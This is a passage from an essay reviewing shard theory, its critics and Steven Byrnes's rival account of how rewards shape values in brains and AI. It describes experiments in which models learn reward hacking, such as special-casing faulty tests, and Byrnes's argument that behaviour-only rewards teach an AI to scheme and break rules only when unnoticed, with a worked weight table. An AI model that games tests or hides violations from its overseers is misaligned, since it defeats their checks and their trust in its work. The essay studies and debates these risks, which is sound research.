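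The distinction is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with Turner's 2022 definition. Suppose a coding problem comes with a faulty test. A correct program fails the test, and a program that treats the faulty input as a special case passes. A model that reliably writes the special case is choosing reward over completing the task. Turner now says that such behaviour doesn't reveal the motive, and that even a model that writes "to get higher reward" in its reasoning may be using a loose phrase for doing well or imitating what it has read about AI. That is true, but the 2022 definition depended only on choices.

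His newer prediction is narrower. He expects that ordinary reinforcement learning, without any instruction to maximise reward, will not produce a system that both chooses reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and tries to influence the reward signal. He considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have read about reward long before reinforcement learning begins. His argument that habits form before the agent can think about reward therefore no longer holds, at least for these systems. The rest of the mechanism still applies. If a model already has thoughts about reward, reinforcement can strengthen those thoughts into something like a shard that seeks reward.

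### Good answers for bad reasons

Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz, whom Turner mentored, tested what training strengthens when the labels contain no mistakes. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini solve coding problems, each with test cases, one of which was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. Under this prompt it hacked 28 per cent of the time, as judged by a second language model.

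The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and selected honest ones. Azarbal then searched these by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o-mini on the answers with their original prompts, and another on the same answers with the encouragement to hack deleted from the prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the first version hacked less than the model had before fine-tuning. The second hacked significantly more, although every program it had trained on was honest.

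The update rule helps to explain how this could happen. For a language model, the action a is everything it writes, including the reasoning before the answer, and log π(a | s) is a sum over every word or piece of a word. The label depends only on the final program, but the update raises the probability of all the text. The reasoning mentioned the test cases in half of the training examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and identified one of them as wrong in 20 per cent. In one example, the reasoning discussed building in a workaround for the wrong tests, but the final function was correct. With the prompt deleted, the model learned to produce reasoning like this without being asked. Like the adult in the baby's example, the reasoning gained credit for success because it was present when success occurred.

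Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that shows no obvious sign of it. This works mainly between copies of the same model, so the researchers fine-tuned other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which both hacked a lot to begin with. But every model hacked more after training without the original prompt than after training with it. Subliminal learning is therefore not the whole explanation, although it may add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

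Turner counted the result as a win for the view that reward carves particular circuits into a network. In the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, one commenter made a point that weakens this. Fine-tuning clearly makes a line of reasoning more likely when it led to a good answer, but it may not strengthen the computation that produced the reasoning, as shard theorists claim. The gradient favours whichever change most easily makes the text more probable, and that could involve a different computation. Another commenter proposed training on the programs without the reasoning to see whether the effect disappeared, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. Until someone does it, the reasoning is the most likely cause but remains unproven. The researchers found the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think it is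 why leading models hack.

Oliver Daniels, another commenter, thought that researchers had long worried about policies that earn reward for the wrong reasons. He thought the interesting question shard theory raised was how far the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on the path that training takes. Later experiments bear on this question. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and found that models from Alibaba's Qwen family learned to hack very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for hacks. Pope's reply to Dai would lead one to expect this result.

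*SimHack* (2026) covers 325 training runs on coding problems, under 33 training recipes. When hacking took off depended on the recipe and on chance, as well as on the model's initial tendency to hack. Putting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse. The researchers also built a simulator that forecasts when hacking will begin. Using it to order the problems and pick out risky ones delayed the onset by 96.6 per cent. Shard theorists hope to make similar predictions about values from a history of rewards, but the simulator predicts only when one behaviour will start. The role of chance also suggests that the same recipe can leave two models with different tendencies.

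If a model's reasons for a rewarded action shape what it learns, then changing its view of reward hacking ought to change how the hacking generalises. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a result that fits this idea less comfortably. Researchers fine-tuned a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then trained it by reinforcement on 103 coding problems with faulty tests that it could cheat. The documents did not prevent the hacking from spreading into wider misbehaviour. Perhaps they changed what the model would say about hacking but not the computations that ran while it hacked. A shard theorist who gives that answer needs a way to identify those computations other than by the model's later behaviour.

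## September 2022: the account of human values

In September 2022, Pope and Turner applied the mechanism to people in *The shard theory of human values*, the central essay of the sequence. Turner's reason for studying people was that they are the only general intelligences known to develop values that suit people, so anyone hoping to produce such values in a machine should find out how children acquire them.

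"The shard theory of human values" illustrates the idea with a friend's smile. Seeing the smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, the person develops a friendship shard. The example assumes that a smile triggers reward, and much of the debate about the essay is over how much is genetic and how much a person has to learn.

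### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out "basically (locally) randomly initialized". "Locally" matters because genes largely determine which regions connect to which, while the fine wiring within each region starts out more or less random and learning then changes it. Similarly, programmers arrange the layers of an image-recognition network by hand and fill its parameters with random numbers.

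Pope and Turner also assume that the brain learns by predicting what it will sense or think next and adjusting when it is wrong, which gradually builds a world model without any reward. Lastly, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning. Inborn circuits in the brainstem and midbrain release reward, which makes the thoughts that preceded it more likely in similar contexts, much as the update rule does for a policy. They suspect that this inborn learning rule is crude and that people later learn to assign credit more cleverly.

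Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that the cortex starts out random. Pope defended it by pointing out that the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, which hold 6 billion bits at two bits each. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, far too little to specify them one by one. A commenter replied that a short program can produce a very long output. A rule such as "connect each cell to its neighbours" takes few bits and could determine billions of synapses. The genome's size therefore rules out genes encoding everything an adult knows, but not a large stock of inborn rules.

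Turner said that the account of how shards form could hold without this assumption. But if it were false, he would wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found, and he would put less weight on the whole account.

### Why genes cannot point at death

If learning does most of the fine wiring, genes can't specify in advance which neurons will encode a learned concept, a difficulty Turner (2022) had described two months earlier in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. A programmer who wants an AI to value trees has the same problem. The AI will probably learn what a tree is, but before training nobody knows which parts of the network will encode the concept, so the programmer can't write code in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. Similarly, a child learns about death at some point, but the concept ends up in whichever neurons learning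 recruits, so no gene can build a circuit that monitors those neurons and triggers fear. Turner thinks the same holds for recognising a sunk cost, a swindle, a person of higher status, or one's own thoughts of cheating on a partner.

The senses are different, because the nerves from the eye arrive at a predictable place. Genes could wire a detector for cute faces to the retina and connect it to the release of reward. Turner concludes that people get their values from learning and fairly simple inborn machinery of this kind. He sets out two alternatives, in which genes can find learned concepts either by a method that AI researchers might copy or by one that they cannot.

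Genes might be able to locate a learned concept if it formed in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner's counterexample is people blind from birth, whose brains develop very different functional areas. A circuit that looked for the concept of a person where sighted people have it would look in the wrong place in a blind person's brain, but blind people still care about others. He allowed that evolution might have found some other kind of detector, but at first put the chance below 4 per cent. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he gave about 8 per cent to the possibility that genes access several interesting mental events. In August 2022 he lowered this to 3 per cent, partly because of Daniel Lehrman's criticism, in the 1950s, of the idea that chicks peck by instinct. Lehrman cited research by Kuo, who had traced pecking to movements that the chick makes while still in the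 egg. This is weak support for Turner, because it shows only that an apparently innate behaviour has a developmental history, which genes may still have arranged.

Jacob Cannell, who had argued years earlier that the brain is a general learning machine, objected that genes don't need to specify where a concept is in the brain. They only need to specify a simple detector that tends to fire when the concept is active. For example, a newly hatched chick follows large moving things nearby. These are nearly always its parents, so the detector's signal can become linked to the chick's learned concept of a parent. As expected with such a simple detector, a chick can also attach itself to a human or a glider. Turner replied that the senses directly report large moving things, so these were never inaccessible to genes, and that he could think of no comparable detector for "someone is cheating me".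 Pope agreed that genes steer learning through the senses in this way.

Another commenter pointed out that an inborn detector could work in two ways. It might only trigger reward, in which case the chick's attachment develops from reinforced behaviour, as shard theory requires. Or it might help define a learned concept that directly influences decisions. The commenter saw no way to rule out either and expected both to be true. Imprinting alone isn't evidence for one over the other, because a chick would follow its parent in both cases.

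Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, argued that the most important signals come from inside the body. Animals were managing hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex, and the newer parts of the brain learn in part to predict what the older systems will do. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers the older systems' chemical fear response. Turner conceded that his essay should have discussed this older machinery, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. Even without such access, Kulveit's point makes it harder to call the inborn reward circuitry "crude", as Pope and Turner did. A person with richer inborn signals could still form shards, but genes would have more influence over which ones.

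### The baby and the juice

LawrenceC's example of a baby with a shard for juice comes from the September essay. Pope and Turner follow the baby through several stages and describe the result as speculation. They suppose that genes build a circuit that releases reward when the taste buds detect sugar and the body is hungry.

At first the baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip from it. Reward strengthens this behavior, and after a few repetitions she grabs juice when she sees it within reach. This is still only a reflex, so if the pouch is behind her, she behaves as if there were no juice.

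Meanwhile, the baby has been learning a simple model of the room through prediction, and the model now includes a pouch she can't see. One day she happens to turn round and sees the pouch, and her existing reflex makes her grab it. The reward strengthens both the grab and the turn before it, so she becomes more likely to turn when her world model places juice behind her. Her tendency to go for juice now depends on what she believes as well as what she sees. This is why Pope and Turner define a circuit's context by the inputs that reach it inside the brain.

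By learning to predict, she has also learned what her own movements cause. A rule such as "if this movement will bring the pouch into view, make it" leads to reward, so it grows stronger, and several such rules together amount to crude planning. By then she has other shards too, perhaps including one that draws her towards a friendly adult. If she kept turning between the adult and the juice, she would reach neither, so learning favours settling on one plan. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding on plans. The juice shard bids for plans that her world model predicts will end in drinking juice, and may bid against others.

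Pope and Turner stress that the baby's juice shard bids for juice, not for activation of the sugar circuit. No thought about reward had helped the baby find the pouch, so credit assignment had no such thought to strengthen. Turner's pizza-eater does not come to seek reward for the same reason.

That explains why the baby need not want reward, but it is less clear that she must want juice. If she was also expecting a sweet taste when she turned round, that expectation was active too and would have gained credit, as the adult did in the earlier worked example. She might then want the taste, and a sweetener would satisfy her as well as juice. Pope and Turner hold that the shard attaches to objects in the world because of the order in which a brain learns its concepts. This conjecture about development could be tested on infants, but the story doesn't establish it.

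### Refusing the wire

The same account is supposed to explain why most people don't want to stimulate their own reward circuits directly, which alignment researchers call wireheading. Once grown up, the baby would refuse an electrode that kept her sugar circuit firing, like Turner's robot at its reward button. Her world model correctly predicts that the electrode would bring enormous reward, but also that she would stop buying juice and seeing her friends, so her juice and friendship shards both bid against the operation. Only a shard that aimed at reward itself would bid for it, and her history has given her no strong shard of that kind.

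The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought this got people wrong. People spend hours a day on social media, television and video games, which he saw as ways of hacking a reward system that evolved for other purposes. He asked why some people become addicted to fentanyl and others don't. The commenter GeneSmith replied that shard theory is about something narrower. Millions of people know that electrodes in the brain could give them extraordinary pleasure, but he knew of nobody who had them implanted for recreation. He thought no other theory explained this as well.

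Brain surgery is dangerous and expensive, however, so people have ordinary reasons to refuse it, and drugs are a better comparison. On Pope and Turner's account, someone who has never taken heroin has no shard for it, however well they understand what it does, and each dose helps build one. The theory therefore predicts reluctance before the first dose and a growing pull afterwards. People often do behave this way, but most accounts of addiction predict the same. To answer Miller's question about who becomes addicted, a shard theorist would have to know how people's reward circuits differ from birth and what else each person has come to value.

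### Explaining behaviour after the fact

Pope and Turner offered several facts about people as evidence. One, from the philosopher Peter Singer, is that most people would ruin their shoes to pull a drowning child from a pond but would not spend the price of the shoes to save a child far away. In shard theory, the habit of helping grew out of occasions when somebody in need was close by and visible. A distant child shares few features with those occasions, so the shard for helping activates weakly.

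This explanation is more than a redescription only if it links differences in upbringing to differences in giving. A child whose parents praised her for sending pocket money to a family abroad should grow into an adult who gives more to strangers, even if she is no more willing than her neighbours to jump into a pond to save a child. An evolutionary psychologist would explain the gap between helping nearby and distant people by saying that our ancestors could help only people near them, and has no particular reason to expect this difference.

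Pope and Turner treat obedience in the same way. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. About 65 per cent of volunteers went up to the strongest shock when the victim was in another room, about 40 per cent when the victim was in the same room, and about 30 per cent when they had to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate. Only about a fifth did so when the experimenter gave the orders by telephone. A shard theorist can say that people learned to obey when parents and teachers were present, and learned not to hurt others when they could see the hurt, so each shard weakens when the situation is less like the ones in which it formed.

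The theory matches the direction of both effects, but Milgram's results had been famous for decades, and anyone who thinks vivid things carry more weight in decisions would have guessed them too. Reinforcement history would appear to have an effect separate from vividness if, for example, people who had spent years taking orders by radio obeyed the experimenter on the telephone more often than others did.

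Projection bias makes a better case. People choosing a snack for next week tend to choose according to their current hunger, and they are more likely to pick chocolate over fruit when hungry. Economists usually say that people wrongly predict their future tastes. Pope and Turner say that many adults know they will crave the chocolate later, but that their craving shards are mostly inactive just after they have eaten, so the shards concerned with health determine the choice. An experimenter could separate the two accounts by asking people both which snack they choose and how much they will want the chocolate. If people who have just eaten predict their craving correctly and still choose the fruit, they have not made the mistake that economists attribute to them.

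The sunk-cost fallacy is the tendency to continue with something because one has already invested in it, such as sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Pope expected that a proper understanding of human learning would predict this specific bias. A shard theorist might say that adults praise children for finishing things and scold them for waste, so plans to carry on receive strong bids. But children are also rewarded when they give up on things that bore them, and without a record of both kinds of reward, nobody can say which tendency should win. In the discussion of his genome essay, Turner rejected the idea that such biases come from limited computing power, because limited computing power could explain almost any behaviour. A shard explanation has the same problem if it invents a reward history to fit the bias.

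They try to answer this complaint with an example about sunflowers. Suppose somebody claims that being surrounded by tall sunflowers makes people timid and easier to sell things to. Pope and Turner look for rewards that could have produced a shard with this effect and find only pleasant experiences of looking at flowers. Since nothing in most people's past would have built such a shard, the theory implies that the claim is false.

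So the theory does rule something out, but only a claim that no one believes on any theory. If psychologists did find that sunflowers make people timid, a shard theorist could probably suggest a cause. Tall sunflowers tower over small children much as adults do, and the earlier example showed how readily credit goes to features that merely happen to be present. The theory would face a meaningful test if someone recorded a learner's rewards first and then listed the behaviours that should not appear, which is easier with an artificial network than with a person.

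### Are values inherited?

In October 2022 Miller published a long criticism of the essay. He saw the essay as a new version of the "blank slate", the view that nearly everything in the mind comes from experience. He granted that no such theory treats the mind as completely blank, and that shard theory allows for inborn rewards. But he thought its assumption that the cortex starts out random conflicted with decades of research on heritability.

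Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary:

heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose scores for political conservatism correlate at 0.6 between identical twins and at 0.4 between fraternal twins. The heritability is then twice the difference, or 0.4. Researchers attribute the remaining 0.2 of the identical twins' correlation to the home the twins shared.

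Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 0.49. He put the heritability of both political values and personality traits at about 40 per cent. He also listed studies that found some heritability in food preferences, moral intuitions, religiousness and vegetarianism. Brain-imaging studies find genetic influence on the structure of every part of the cortex.

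Turner replied that a trait can be heritable without genes encoding it. Mathematical ability appears to be heritable, yet our ancestors faced no selection for algebra. Genes might affect how fast or in what way the brain regions that usually come to handle mathematics learn, or they might bias the random wiring those regions start with. He expected the same to be true of cognitive biases. Pope added that he had always assumed genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He argued that inborn reward circuits must vary between individuals, because otherwise breeders could not have produced tame foxes by selection.

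The replies remove the contradiction, because a correlation between twins doesn't show how a gene has its effect. Someone might inherit a stronger reward from other people's approval, enjoy agreeing with respected elders, and so become conservative in a conservative town or radical in a radical one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev makes the related point that twin studies count an interaction between genes and the shared home as heritability. If some children inherit a greater readiness to absorb their parents' politics, identical twins will share this effect fully and fraternal twins only half of it, so the formula adds it to the genetic share. Of the 0.4 in the example, 0.3 might come from genes acting alone and 0.1 from the way those genes respond to a particular home.

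But Pope also said that shard theory doesn't strongly predict any level of heritability and probably excludes only extreme genetic determinism. Miller's figures therefore can neither refute nor support the theory.

The 2015 meta-analysis found that the family home typically had negligible effects, which is more awkward for shard theory. Parents hand out many of the rewards in a child's early life, so if rewards create values, we would expect siblings to resemble each other partly because they share parents. A shard theorist can say that parents reward each child differently, that friends matter more, or that children with different inborn reward circuits experience the same praise differently. Any of these may be true, but each makes it harder to predict a person's values from a history that an outsider could observe.

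Miller also argued that if learning takes over after birth, heritability should fall with age. For intelligence it rises, from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Pope disputed the inference because the reward system acts throughout life. An untrained artificial agent behaves at random and reflects its reward function more and more as training goes on. Byrnes gave the example of a sheltered child whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who doesn't meet any until she leaves home. On this view, heritability should rise as people gain experience. It does for intelligence, and for helpfulness between the ages of two and seven. But for personality, a meta-analysis of 24 studies that Miller cited found small declines, so the evidence is more mixed than either side's argument suggests.

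Miller and Turner agreed on more than their exchange at first suggested. Miller had taken Turner to be arguing that genes would need to scan an adult brain to encode its features, an argument that would also make the evolution of a spine impossible. Turner explained that he meant only that no inborn circuit fires if and only if a person is thinking about death. He accepted that evolution has made animals good at avoiding death. To show what difference his claim could make, he imagined frogs that learn to recognise a dangerous kind of undercurrent, one that gives no sign their senses can detect directly. Evolution might then be unable to give them an inborn fear of it, however many frogs the undercurrent killed. He admitted that biologists would probably never notice the missing fear, because they study the dangers that animals do avoid.

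### Conditioning, instruction and culture

In *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (2024), Rishika Bose, then a recent cognitive science graduate, compared the theory with psychological research on learning. Bose found that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect a signal or an action with what follows. A rat that learns to fear a tone in one cage and loses the fear in another often fears the tone again when it is back in the first cage. A shard theorist would expect a value to come and go with its context in the same way.

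Bose argues that the theory neglects top-down influences, by which a person's existing goals and expectations shape what they notice and learn. These could make the learning of values less local than the juice story suggests. For example, if an experimenter tells volunteers that a blue square means a shock is coming, their bodies react with fear when the square appears, even if nobody has ever shocked them in its presence. Pope and Turner can answer that thoughts belong to a shard's context, so that the word "shock" activates something the volunteers learned from earlier pain. That is plausible, but it allows a single sentence to connect an old shard to a completely new situation, and the theory must then explain which sentences can do this. Bose later commented that shard theory is probably right about very basic reinforcement learners, and wondered whether more advanced ones would develop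 higher-level goals.

People learn many of their values through language. Cannell argued that humans learn what death is from other people, and fear it as soon as they understand it because the dead can do nothing. Miller objected that thousands of other species have elaborate defences against dying but no culture. Cannell replied that the fear people learn through culture is far more general than those defences, and that human babies are unafraid of most things that could kill them. Shard theory can accommodate this learned fear fairly easily. A person who likes juice and friends will bid against any plan that ends in death, because they would then have neither, even if no one ever rewarded their thoughts about death.

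Values such as honesty, patriotism and avoiding pork for religious reasons are harder to derive from rewards like sugar and smiles. A critic can say that children absorb such values mainly by learning to predict how the people around them talk and behave, with reward playing a minor part. A commenter on Turner's genome essay cited evidence that culture affects even perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari did not experience the illusion. The researchers think people learn to see the illusion by growing up among the square corners of modern buildings. The result supports Pope and Turner's view that vision is not fixed at birth, but it also fits the critic's argument, because the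 undergraduates learned to see the lines as unequal without being rewarded for it.

Twin studies can't settle how much culture contributes, because twins who grow up in one country share most of its culture with everyone else in the sample, and an influence that everyone shares produces no variation to measure.

Pope and Turner would say that predicting what honest people do is different from wanting to be honest, since a good swindler can predict it too. On their account, a child starts to care about honesty when honest thoughts have led to reward, often other people's approval. The account therefore depends heavily on the circuits that detect approval. They mention a person who sends a drunken text message and feels embarrassed the next day, and the embarrassment seems to act as a punishment. No gene can contain a detector for embarrassing text messages, and they admit that they don't know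 how the brain delivers the punishment. Byrnes's work on inborn social drives is largely an attempt to fill this gap.

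## 2022 onward: Steven Byrnes's rival account of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, works on the problem that Pope and Turner left open with the drunken text message. His explanation of the sender's embarrassment is part of a theory of the whole brain, which he set out in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts he began in 2022 and revised in January 2026. He uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a machine that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects using the same kinds of algorithm as the brain. He agrees with shard theorists about much of how values form, but he is far more worried about what reward will do to such a machine.

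### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem learns from scratch, so its output is useless early in life and improves with experience. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes wire it for particular jobs, such as raising goosebumps in the cold, coordinating the muscles for vomiting, and sending reward to the learning subsystem. A squirrel's cortex and a person's could run similar learning algorithms and still learn different things, because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's might reward gaining status.

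On this view, animals have good reason to process visual input twice. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird. Its visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but genes can't access the neurons that do so, just as Turner argued they can't access a learned concept of death. The mouse therefore needs a separate, inborn detector in the brainstem. Byrnes thinks people have inborn detectors too, such as a brainstem mechanism that draws a newborn's attention to faces.

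He presents all this as his own view and says neuroscientists have no consensus on it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his account a remarkable synthesis. Its writer had long suspected that evolution gave the brain many specialised learning objectives.

### One thought through the loop

Byrnes describes a thought, such as a hungry person's "I'm going to eat candy right now," as a pattern of activity across much of the cortex. In his account, a person's senses and world model limit which thoughts are possible. For example, someone looking at an empty desk can't sincerely think they are seeing a cat on it.

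Hundreds or thousands of small circuits, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, take this pattern as input. Each has learned to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. One predicts a sweet taste, while others predict tears or goosebumps. Their combined output is a scorecard for the thought. Different people store the concept of candy in different neurons, but genes can fix the location of the scorecard's "sweet taste soon" entry, so inborn circuits can use it.

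One of the predictors estimates the thought's valence, meaning how good or bad it is overall. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information, such as hunger and pain, and either keeps the estimate or replaces it. If the final valence is strongly positive, the thought persists and starts to control the muscles, and the person gets up to fetch the candy. If it is strongly negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another, such as going for a walk. Afterwards, the predictors adjust towards what happened, and the cortex becomes more likely to produce thoughts that receive a good valence.

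Byrnes thinks animals compare such plans one at a time, because considering two at once would need different patterns in the same neurons. Recordings from rats at a fork in a maze fit this, since the rats appear to imagine first one path and then the other.

Byrnes bases his claim that the steering subsystem can overrule a learned guess partly on another experiment on rats. The rats learned that a lever came before a squirt of water about as salty as the Dead Sea, and they avoided the lever. When researchers then made the rats crave salt for the first time, the rats approached the lever at once, before tasting salt in their new state. No past reward could have taught them to do this. On Byrnes's account, one predictor still guessed that the lever was bad, another predicted a salty taste, and inborn circuits that detect a shortage of salt made that prediction attractive. A shard theorist can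 accept this explanation only by allowing inborn reward circuits to respond to what an animal expects as well as to what it tastes.

### How much is inborn?

In LawrenceC's summary of shard theory, genes fix little beyond rewards and the learning algorithm. LawrenceC wrote that Byrnes instead puts social instincts and complex drives such as disgust into the steering subsystem. Byrnes replied in a comment that this was confused, and that he more or less endorsed the position LawrenceC had contrasted with his own.

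Byrnes used disgust as an example. The facial movements and feelings of disgust are inborn, but the concept is learned and differs between cultures. What disgusts a particular person is also mostly learned, and it is stored in predictors that feed an inborn circuit, which also receives tastes and smells directly. Byrnes was unsure about LawrenceC's own example, obeying authority. He suspected that a few simple inborn reactions contribute to status hierarchies, but a child could learn through ordinary reinforcement not to annoy a classmate who hits people.

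After this correction, the theories differ more over how elaborate the reward circuits are than over whether genes encode values. Pope and Turner called these circuits crude, while Byrnes expects them to explain much of human morality.

### Can a thought trigger reward?

Shard theorists disagree about whether reward circuits can respond to the learned world model. Byrnes is sure they can. In *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he gives the example of someone who hears a confusing remark from an important person and realises an hour later that it was a compliment. The listener gets a reward at the moment of realising, from thinking alone.

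He uses a spider to explain how this could work. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that one is hiding nearby. If the detector were the only source of punishment, a person could close their eyes and feel better, and would gradually learn that hidden spiders are harmless. But if a predictor has learned to anticipate the fright that visible spiders cause, it also responds to the thought of a hidden spider, which activates many of the same concepts. The predictor's output goes to the steering subsystem, which issues a real punishment, so the person keeps avoiding hidden spiders.

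Byrnes applies the same mechanism to other people. His Sympathy Reward responds to the belief that a friend is happy or suffering, even if the friend is far away. His Approval Reward responds to the thought of being admired. Someone who imagines how they look to a friend gets a faint version of the reward that the friend's actual approval would bring, and Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day. He thinks this is part of what we call pride. If a person's friends like baggy jeans, wearing a pair feels good even at home alone. The embarrassment over the text message would be a similar punishment, triggered when the sender imagines how the message looked to its reader.

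In Pope and Turner's account, the friendship shard grows out of rewards for visible smiles. Once formed, it can make a person want to help a friend who will never find out, even if the private thought of helping is not rewarding in itself. In Byrnes's account, that thought is rewarding in itself, so it can keep training the person when nobody else is there. Byrnes adds that some highly capable sociopaths understand the world and other people perfectly well but appear to lack some of the usual social instincts, which suggests that general learning ability does not produce kindness by itself. A shard theorist can agree, since a child with different reward circuits would form different shards.

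### Bids or a value estimate?

In shard theory, several shards bid for and against a plan. Byrnes has the brain score the whole thought with one learned estimate, subject to override. As a simplified model, he suggests treating desires as a weighted sum of the concepts in a thought:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is how active a concept is, and each w is its learned weight. If "drinking juice" has a weight of 3 and "leaving the friendly adult" has a weight of −1, a plan that involves both scores 2. Two shards that bid 3 and −1 would also give a total of 2, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

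The theories differ more in how learning changes the weights. Byrnes's estimate is a prediction, and an error in it changes the weights of the active concepts. The simplest policy-gradient rule does not correct predictions in this way. Byrnes therefore expects experience to keep moving an agent's desires towards an accurate forecast of reward, whereas shard theorists put more emphasis on early habits that last.

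He still agrees with Turner that such an agent need not aim at reward. It plans with the learned estimate, which can differ from the reward itself. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug that would trigger their reward circuits, because their estimate of taking it is negative. Byrnes also describes something very like the formation of a shard. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out to check Twitter. After enough repetitions, he began reaching for it without knowing why.

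### Rewards that see only behaviour

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist, including those that score a language model's answers. In February 2025 he published *Self-dialogue*, an argument between an optimist and a pessimist that he began without knowing which side would win. They debate whether behaviorist rewards would cause a brain-like AGI to scheme, which means acting cooperatively while looking for a chance to escape control.

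The pessimist imagines a machine that gives you a cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes. You come to want the cookies rather than the clouds, and would happily break into the machine. By the same reasoning, an AI should want to seize its reward button. The optimist imagines a hidden device that stimulates your reward system whenever you look at wispy clouds. You would come to like looking at clouds, and learning about the device wouldn't immediately change that. The pessimist accepts that the cookie example works only because the cookie is a visible object that arrives just before the reward. The optimist accepts that an AI that could watch a person press its reward button would come to want the button, and proposes hiding the scoring from the AI.

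They also agree that rewards for behaviour shape desires about behaviour. If an AI earns reward for saying what it believes, it will eventually say something it is only 95 per cent sure of and earn the same reward. Because the reward depends only on the action, it doesn't favour an honest motive.

The decisive step is that the people who score the AI will sometimes miss a violation, so they punish noticeable rule-breaking consistently but rule-breaking in general inconsistently. To see the effect in Byrnes's weighted sum, suppose an unnoticed violation earns 1 and a noticed one earns −1. The AI has one weight for "this breaks a rule" and another for "someone would notice", and after each event every active weight changes by half of the prediction error.

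| Stage | Weight on breaking a rule | Weight on being noticed | Estimate for an unnoticed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a noticed violation | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| After a later unnoticed one | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| After many of both | 1 | −2 | 1 |

In the long run, the AI associates punishment entirely with being noticed, so breaking a rule in secret looks attractive. It need not think about human opinion, since it may just dislike the kind of violation that people tend to notice.

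But the second row of figures is still compatible with the optimist's view. After one punishment, the AI expects every violation to be bad, and if it acts on that estimate, it never makes the discovery in the third row. Byrnes calls a foresighted version of this "deliberate incomplete exploration", as when someone stays away from nicotine to avoid addiction. The optimist hopes that accurate scoring early in training will produce an AI that protects its good habits in the same way, similar to how Turner's robot leaves its reward button alone.

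The pessimist answers that an AI cannot learn the rules without sometimes breaking them, and that much of this learning happens before it has any foresight. Without intending to deceive anyone, it might leave out something barely worth mentioning and be rewarded. There is no sharp line between small omissions and concealment, just as there is none between flattery and manipulation. The optimist then cites a claim by Pope and Nora Belrose that training would dismantle the circuits for a secret plot because they do nothing useful. The pessimist replies that language models remember the name of an obscure street in Minnesota through billions of examples where it is irrelevant. The optimist concedes after the pessimist adds that a plot running on every query might be wasteful, but a circuit that only noticed opportunities would take little computation.

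The argument depends heavily on how often undetected violations occur, and on whether the AI groups them with the ones it was punished for. Byrnes's shorter version, *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (July 2025), considers tempting the AI with fake opportunities and punishing it for taking them. He compares the AI to a prisoner who is caught escaping several times and would still leave if a riot opened the gates. But the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, so the comparison shows only that punishment may not remove a desire. In the AI's case, the desire would have to come from the small violations that were rewarded. Byrnes says the basic case for scheming isn't airtight, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the most rewarding strategy.

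He also says it covers only what an AI would like to do, whether or not the AI ever gets the chance, and applies to language models only if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning. In July 2026 Byrnes still thought they got their abilities mainly from imitating human text.

### Building rewards that read thoughts

If social instincts work by responding to thoughts, programmers might give an AI something similar. In "Reward Function Design", Byrnes imagines a powerful being who offers him bargains that harm distant aliens in exchange for benefits at home, with a guarantee that nobody will know. He would accept a speck of dust in one alien's eye to spare 100,000 people from HIV, but would not destroy a planet to get his wife a bubble tea. Byrnes thinks an AI trained on behaviour alone would drift towards the worse bargains, because it would be rewarded for each undetected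 harm. A person who pictures the aliens' suffering finds the thought itself punishing.

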